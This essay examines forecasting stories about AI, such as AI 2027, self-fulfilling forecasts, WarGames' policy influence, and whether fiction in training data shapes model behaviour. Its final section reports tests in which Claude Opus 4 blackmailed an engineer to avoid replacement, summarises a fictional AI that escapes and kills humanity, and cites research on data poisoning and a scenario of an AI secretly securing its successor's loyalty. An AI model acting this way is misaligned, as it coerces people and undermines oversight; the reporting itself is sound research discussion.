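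AI 2027 has two endings, includes estimates of its own uncertainty, and came with prizes for the best rival scenarios. These steps help less than they seem to. The two endings share the same first two and a half years and the same intelligence explosion, so a reader who finishes both has still imagined only one way for AI to become superhuman. Progress doesn't stall in either ending. Events since publication have broadly fit the scenario, but they can't show whether readers gave it a sensible probability.

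Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* felt like science fiction to her, but that his record with the 2021 story made her nervous about dismissing it. He asked her to consider how the 2021 story would have sounded in 2021. He accepts that his record should count for something but not settle the matter. For the 2021 story to come true, AI had to pass through a few stages, from predicting text to chatbots, chains of thought and agents. *AI 2027* requires several more, including AI that never stops learning and entirely new designs. Collier added that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen would have been right.

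The main rival forecast to *AI 2027* is an essay rather than a story, "AI as Normal Technology", which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published in the same month. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue that after a method is invented, businesses need decades to build products around it and reorganise their work. They also doubt that greater intelligence would give a machine anything like the power it has in *AI 2027*, and think people can keep control through ordinary safeguards. Later that year, members of both groups agreed in a joint article that AI was behaving like a normal technology for the time being.

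AI's lack of effect on economic growth doesn't favour either side yet, though it is often cited in support of Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI 2027* also describes a fairly ordinary economy in 2026, with a rising stock market and anxious programmers. The two forecasts differ more about AI research. A doubling in the pace of progress at one company fits what Kokotajlo's team predicted and counts against expectations of slow, steady improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that faster research inside a laboratory isn't the same as faster change outside it. If the story is right, change outside the laboratory should speed up too within about two years, and that answer would no longer hold.

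### A story that isn't a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned against treating films as evidence, included a story in his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and leaves it working on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops aims its makers didn't intend, escapes, makes money and manipulates people. It eventually releases an engineered virus. The survivors come to depend on Sable for treatment, but in the end all humans die.

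Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story in their book as an illustration. They forecast its ending but don't expect events to follow its plot. They compare this to playing chess against a much stronger player, when you can be sure of losing without being able to name the moves. They avoid the mistake Yudkowsky criticised, which is treating a story as evidence, because the book argues for its conclusion separately.

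Yudkowsky and Soares said the real route would differ from the one in their story, so nobody can score the story. If a real AI never releases a virus, that won't count against them. Kokotajlo's team took a greater risk by attaching dates and quantities to its plot, and critics can point to exactly where it went wrong.

### What the story form added

Most of the accurate numbers in both of Kokotajlo's stories came from trends he could have listed in a table. He called the trends the skeleton of the 2021 story and the plot its flesh. The best argument for the story form is that it made him ask questions he would otherwise have missed. While writing about 2026, he realised that millions of people would ask chatbots whether they had feelings, and that companies would have to train the chatbots to give some answer. He predicted that a flat denial wouldn't last, because users would find it boring.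 He now rates this as partly right. Companies did begin with denials, and Anthropic has since moved away from them, but he thinks he overestimated the role of the market.

Writing a story can also expose a gap in a plan. Lifland's team tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes years rather than months. Every draft required governments to cooperate in ways the team couldn't make believable, so the published ending relies on luck. This result reflects the team's own beliefs, and other writers might have managed better, but the team wouldn't have found the gap by only estimating a probability.

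A detailed story can also be used to measure progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how fast events are moving along the path described in *AI 2027*, then stretch the rest of its timeline to match. The story's intelligence explosion runs from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months (21 ÷ 0.65 and 33 ÷ 0.65), which puts the explosion between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it falls between August 2027 and December 2028. The method assumes that events will stay on the predicted path and that their speed will remain constant. The second assumption is doubtful because the story predicts acceleration.

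None of this shows that the story form made the dates more accurate. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had no characters or plot, and its two-year scorecard was also mostly favourable. The story form also made dates harder to change than they would be in an essay or a spreadsheet. Changing the date meant rewriting the plot, so Kokotajlo's team published a year that most of its members already considered too early.

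## Do stories change the future they describe?

A forecast about AI, unlike a forecast of rain, may affect what it predicts, because it reaches the people who build, fund and regulate AI, and they may act differently. Stories have certainly changed some decisions, but it is much harder to show that they changed how a technology turned out. The newest way they might do so is by influencing language models directly, since these models learn from text that includes stories about hostile machines.

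### Forecasts that alter their own odds

A self-affecting forecast changes the chance of what it predicts because people believe it or act on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling kind, using the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear it will fail and withdraw their money. A successful warning makes the predicted event less likely. For example, a film about a deadly plague could persuade governments to stockpile vaccines that then prevent those deaths.

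Under ordinary scoring rules, forecasters score badly when their warnings prevent the disasters they predict. If a forecaster publicly gives a disaster a 90% chance and this persuades a government to prevent it, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 1.62 (lower is better). A rival who said 10% gets 0.02, even though the disaster might have happened if the government had listened to him.

If people react predictably, a forecaster can allow for their reaction. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and each ten points of probability she announces leads to precautions that lower the chance by five points. Announcing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making her forecast wrong, but announcing 40% would lower it to 40%, making her forecast accurate. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast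 that stays accurate after people react to it exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in what people do.

In Merton's example, a bank survives if everyone believes it is safe and fails if everyone believes it will fail. Either forecast, once everyone believes it, comes true and earns a perfect score, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would be as willing to start the panic as to prevent it.

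Novelists don't state probabilities, and they can't easily predict how readers will react. To judge a story's effect, a historian has to work out who read or watched it, what they did next, and what they would have done without it.

### *WarGames* and computer security

The best documented case began on June 4, 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, thinking he is playing a new game. Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar. At a White House meeting the next Wednesday, Reagan put down his notes on missiles and arms talks, retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months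 of memos, studies and meetings led to a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

Pentagon officials already knew of the danger shown in the film. Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew how easily spies could get into such systems. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about shared networks in a 1967 paper. He had ARPANET in mind, and that project's chief scientist begged his superior not to burden it with a security requirement.

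Ware also helped with *WarGames*. Its screenwriters doubted that a military computer could be reached from a public telephone line, so they asked him, and he told them that some officers left a connection open to work from home at weekends. The film therefore conveyed an expert's warning through an entertaining plot. It got a president's attention, while the conference paper had not persuaded even the network's builders. However, the film came out in 1983, sixteen years after the paper, when computers were far more common.

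The White House would probably have issued the directive in some form without the film. *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (The White House, 1984) doesn't mention *WarGames*. It is mostly about foreign spies, and it replaces an earlier directive on the same subject. Aftergood (2012), in *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, describes a still earlier order, from Gerald Ford's administration, that responded to Soviet eavesdropping. Reagan's question more plausibly affected the timing of the new policy and the attention it gave to computers. Officials acted on the film's warning about intruders, but the published directive doesn't address its warning about a machine that can't tell a game from a war.

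The film's effect on the law is also hard to isolate. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress saw clips of the film at hearings on hacking. *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites research by Stephanie Schulte that found every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. But real teenagers were also breaking into computers the year the film came out, and BRG's *Nervous System* credits one group, the 414s from Milwaukee, with prompting the federal law. None of the six bills that followed the hearings passed, though Congress used their ideas in a broader crime act in 1984 and in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

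*WarGames* had limited success as a warning. Congress objected to giving the NSA power over civilian computers and took that power away. Kaplan writes that the subject then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years, until a series of real intrusions shocked officials who had never heard of the directive. But the novelist David Brin told Nautilus that retired officers credit *WarGames*, *Dr. Strangelove* and similar works with changes that helped prevent an accidental war. They may be right, but when a war doesn't happen, there are few records to show what prevented it.

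Reagan's government also tried to make an imagined future real. The science fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven led a council of authors and aerospace experts that promoted a shield against nuclear missiles. New America reports that Reagan took language from the council's papers for his 1983 speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, though others, including the physicist Edward Teller and the military chiefs, had also pressed him to pursue missile defence. Asimov and Clarke were among the critics who thought the shield technically impossible. The government spent billions of dollars on it but got very little that could stop a missile, so the president's support was not enough to make the idea work.

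### What AI's builders read

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (Harms, 2025) collects many cases like these. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, published the essay on the day his novel about China and AGI came out. His best example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), which described "atomic bombs". Szilard regarded the book as only fiction, but he remembered it in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms and Szilard set out to prove him wrong. The novel encouraged him to pursue the chain reaction and also made him afraid of it. He later said he kept his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what it could lead to.

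Harms admits that such accounts can mislead. He loves *Dune* and wants technology to transform humanity, but both might come from his temperament rather than one causing the other. Szilard described a particular moment and idea, but most of the evidence about AI's builders is vaguer. Nautilus lists the favourites of technology billionaires, including Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* for Bill Gates and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* for Sergey Brin of Google. Jeff Bezos names Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs run a society of plenty. Elon Musk named the drone ships on which his rockets land after spaceships in the same novels.

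The names of the ships are good evidence that Musk read Banks, but they don't show that Banks changed what Musk built. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, yet billionaires have almost no place in Banks's utopia. The novelist N. K. Jemisin doubts that these men are influenced by science fiction at all, and thinks they claim to be because it makes them seem clever. Cory Doctorow wrote his first novel to show how horrible an economy based on reputation would be, but enthusiastic readers wrote to tell him they were going to build it.

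Inventors can also misremember what inspired them in ways that make a better story. Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team behind the first handheld mobile phone, said in a documentary that *Star Trek* had inspired him. He later took this back and credited the wrist radio in the *Dick Tracy* comic strip. A letter or design note from the time would be better evidence than an interview given decades later.

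Researchers have begun to study this question systematically. For an article published in 2023, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed roughly twenty AI researchers in Britain about their reading. The interviewees linked it to their choice of career and how they explained their work to others, among other things. These influences are more believable than a novel supplying a design, but the sample is small and the evidence again relies on memory.

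If builders do learn from fiction, they learn from a narrow range of stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the hopes and fears in the 300 works they studied into four pairs. In a later study of influential films from 1920 to 2020, they and two colleagues found that only 9 of 116 AI scientists were women. Readers who have absorbed the same few plots will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

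Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, goes further in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) and accuses the AI industry of using science fiction's appeal to overstate what its products can do. He argues that fiction can make certain ideas canonical, whether or not they are valid, at the expense of alternatives. This is a good reason to look for neglected ideas, but it doesn't show that the popular ones are false. AI has recently done many things that sounded like overstatement a few years ago.

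A warning can also help to bring about what it warns of, as in the ending that Yitz's respondents chose for the "Thinkers", who cause the disaster they fear. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and OpenAI's founders had other reasons too. Yudkowsky gave his warnings mostly in essays, but a novel could have the same effect.

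### Readers in Washington and on Wall Street

In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Officials in the scenario's "race" ending reason in much the same way. But American politicians had talked about an AI race with China for years, so Vance could easily have held this view without reading the scenario.

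People at AI companies read the scenario, but evidence that it changed what the companies did is harder to find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter the month it was published. If readers at these companies slow down in response, the forecast will look too early, but if they speed up because they think their rivals are about to win, it may look more accurate than it deserves to.

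A story's effect on investors is quicker to observe. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028 and written with Alap Shah. In Fortune's summary of the plot (Lichtenberg, 2026), AI has replaced huge numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%.

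On Monday the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that many of the companies named in the memo did especially badly. IBM fell 13%, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling, although its authors had clearly said it wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

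Selling shares because of a story can be reasonable. If an investor raises her estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from 2% to 4%, she should value her shares about 0.8% lower (0.02 × 38%), even though she still thinks the crash is very unlikely. Another investor may think the memo is nonsense but sell because she expects others to believe it, which is how Merton's bank failed.

The timing alone can't show how much of the fall the memo caused. Investors had been nervous about AI for weeks, and Guilfoyle (2026), in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, also pointed to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Comparing the companies the memo named with similar companies it left out would be more informative. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Monday's fall also wasn't the crisis in the story, which requires mass unemployment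 and could still happen by 2028.

### Stories as training data

In tests in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of an invented company. The emails showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and the model sometimes threatened to expose him. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic later said the behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

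Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind that statement. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, and that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in that story would. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

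They then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. But this improvement doesn't show that science fiction caused the misbehaviour. Another training set had no stories, only conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and it cut misbehaviour across three such tests to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove science fiction from the original training text and retrain the model, which would have tested the cause more directly. In October 2026 Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

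In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to that test, using much smaller models that they trained from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI from that text, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one.

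| Training text | Questions matching the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions, to about the level of random guessing, and had no effect on the others. After the kind of further training that companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained with bad examples even did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing an answer in a quiz is very different from blackmailing an engineer.

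The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and research as well as novels, and the invented documents included research papers and lectures as well as passages of science fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried stories alone, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a cheerful AI companion, these worked far worse than the mixed documents. Anthropic's researchers did get good results from stories, but their stories described in detail how the AI reasoned and why it behaved well.

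Tice and colleagues had a language model write some of their test questions based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Companies will probably train future models on the scenario too, unless they filter it out. This training could make the events in the scenario slightly more likely. Companies could also use the scenario as Tice and colleagues did, to test models for the behaviour it describes.

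Stories about people may matter just as much. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. When the training set included none of these 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

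The model also copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters and dismissive ones each had an odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees. A retrained model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. In early trials, stories about AIs had no clearly greater effect than stories about people. If this holds for ordinary fiction, a chatbot would be more likely to copy a courteous human adviser who turns on his client than a robot army, which makes the adviser more worrying. HAL would be worrying for the same reason, since he is polite and competent until he starts killing the crew.

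These models were trained on thousands of nearly identical stories in a brief period of extra training, whereas a real novel is a tiny part of a training set of trillions of words. When the researchers mixed their stories with other text, some simple habits survived, but the preference for copying similar characters became much weaker in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. But a large training set may dilute the effect of a few documents less than one would expect. In a 2025 experiment on deliberate sabotage of training data, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that the number needed was no higher for larger models trained on far more text.
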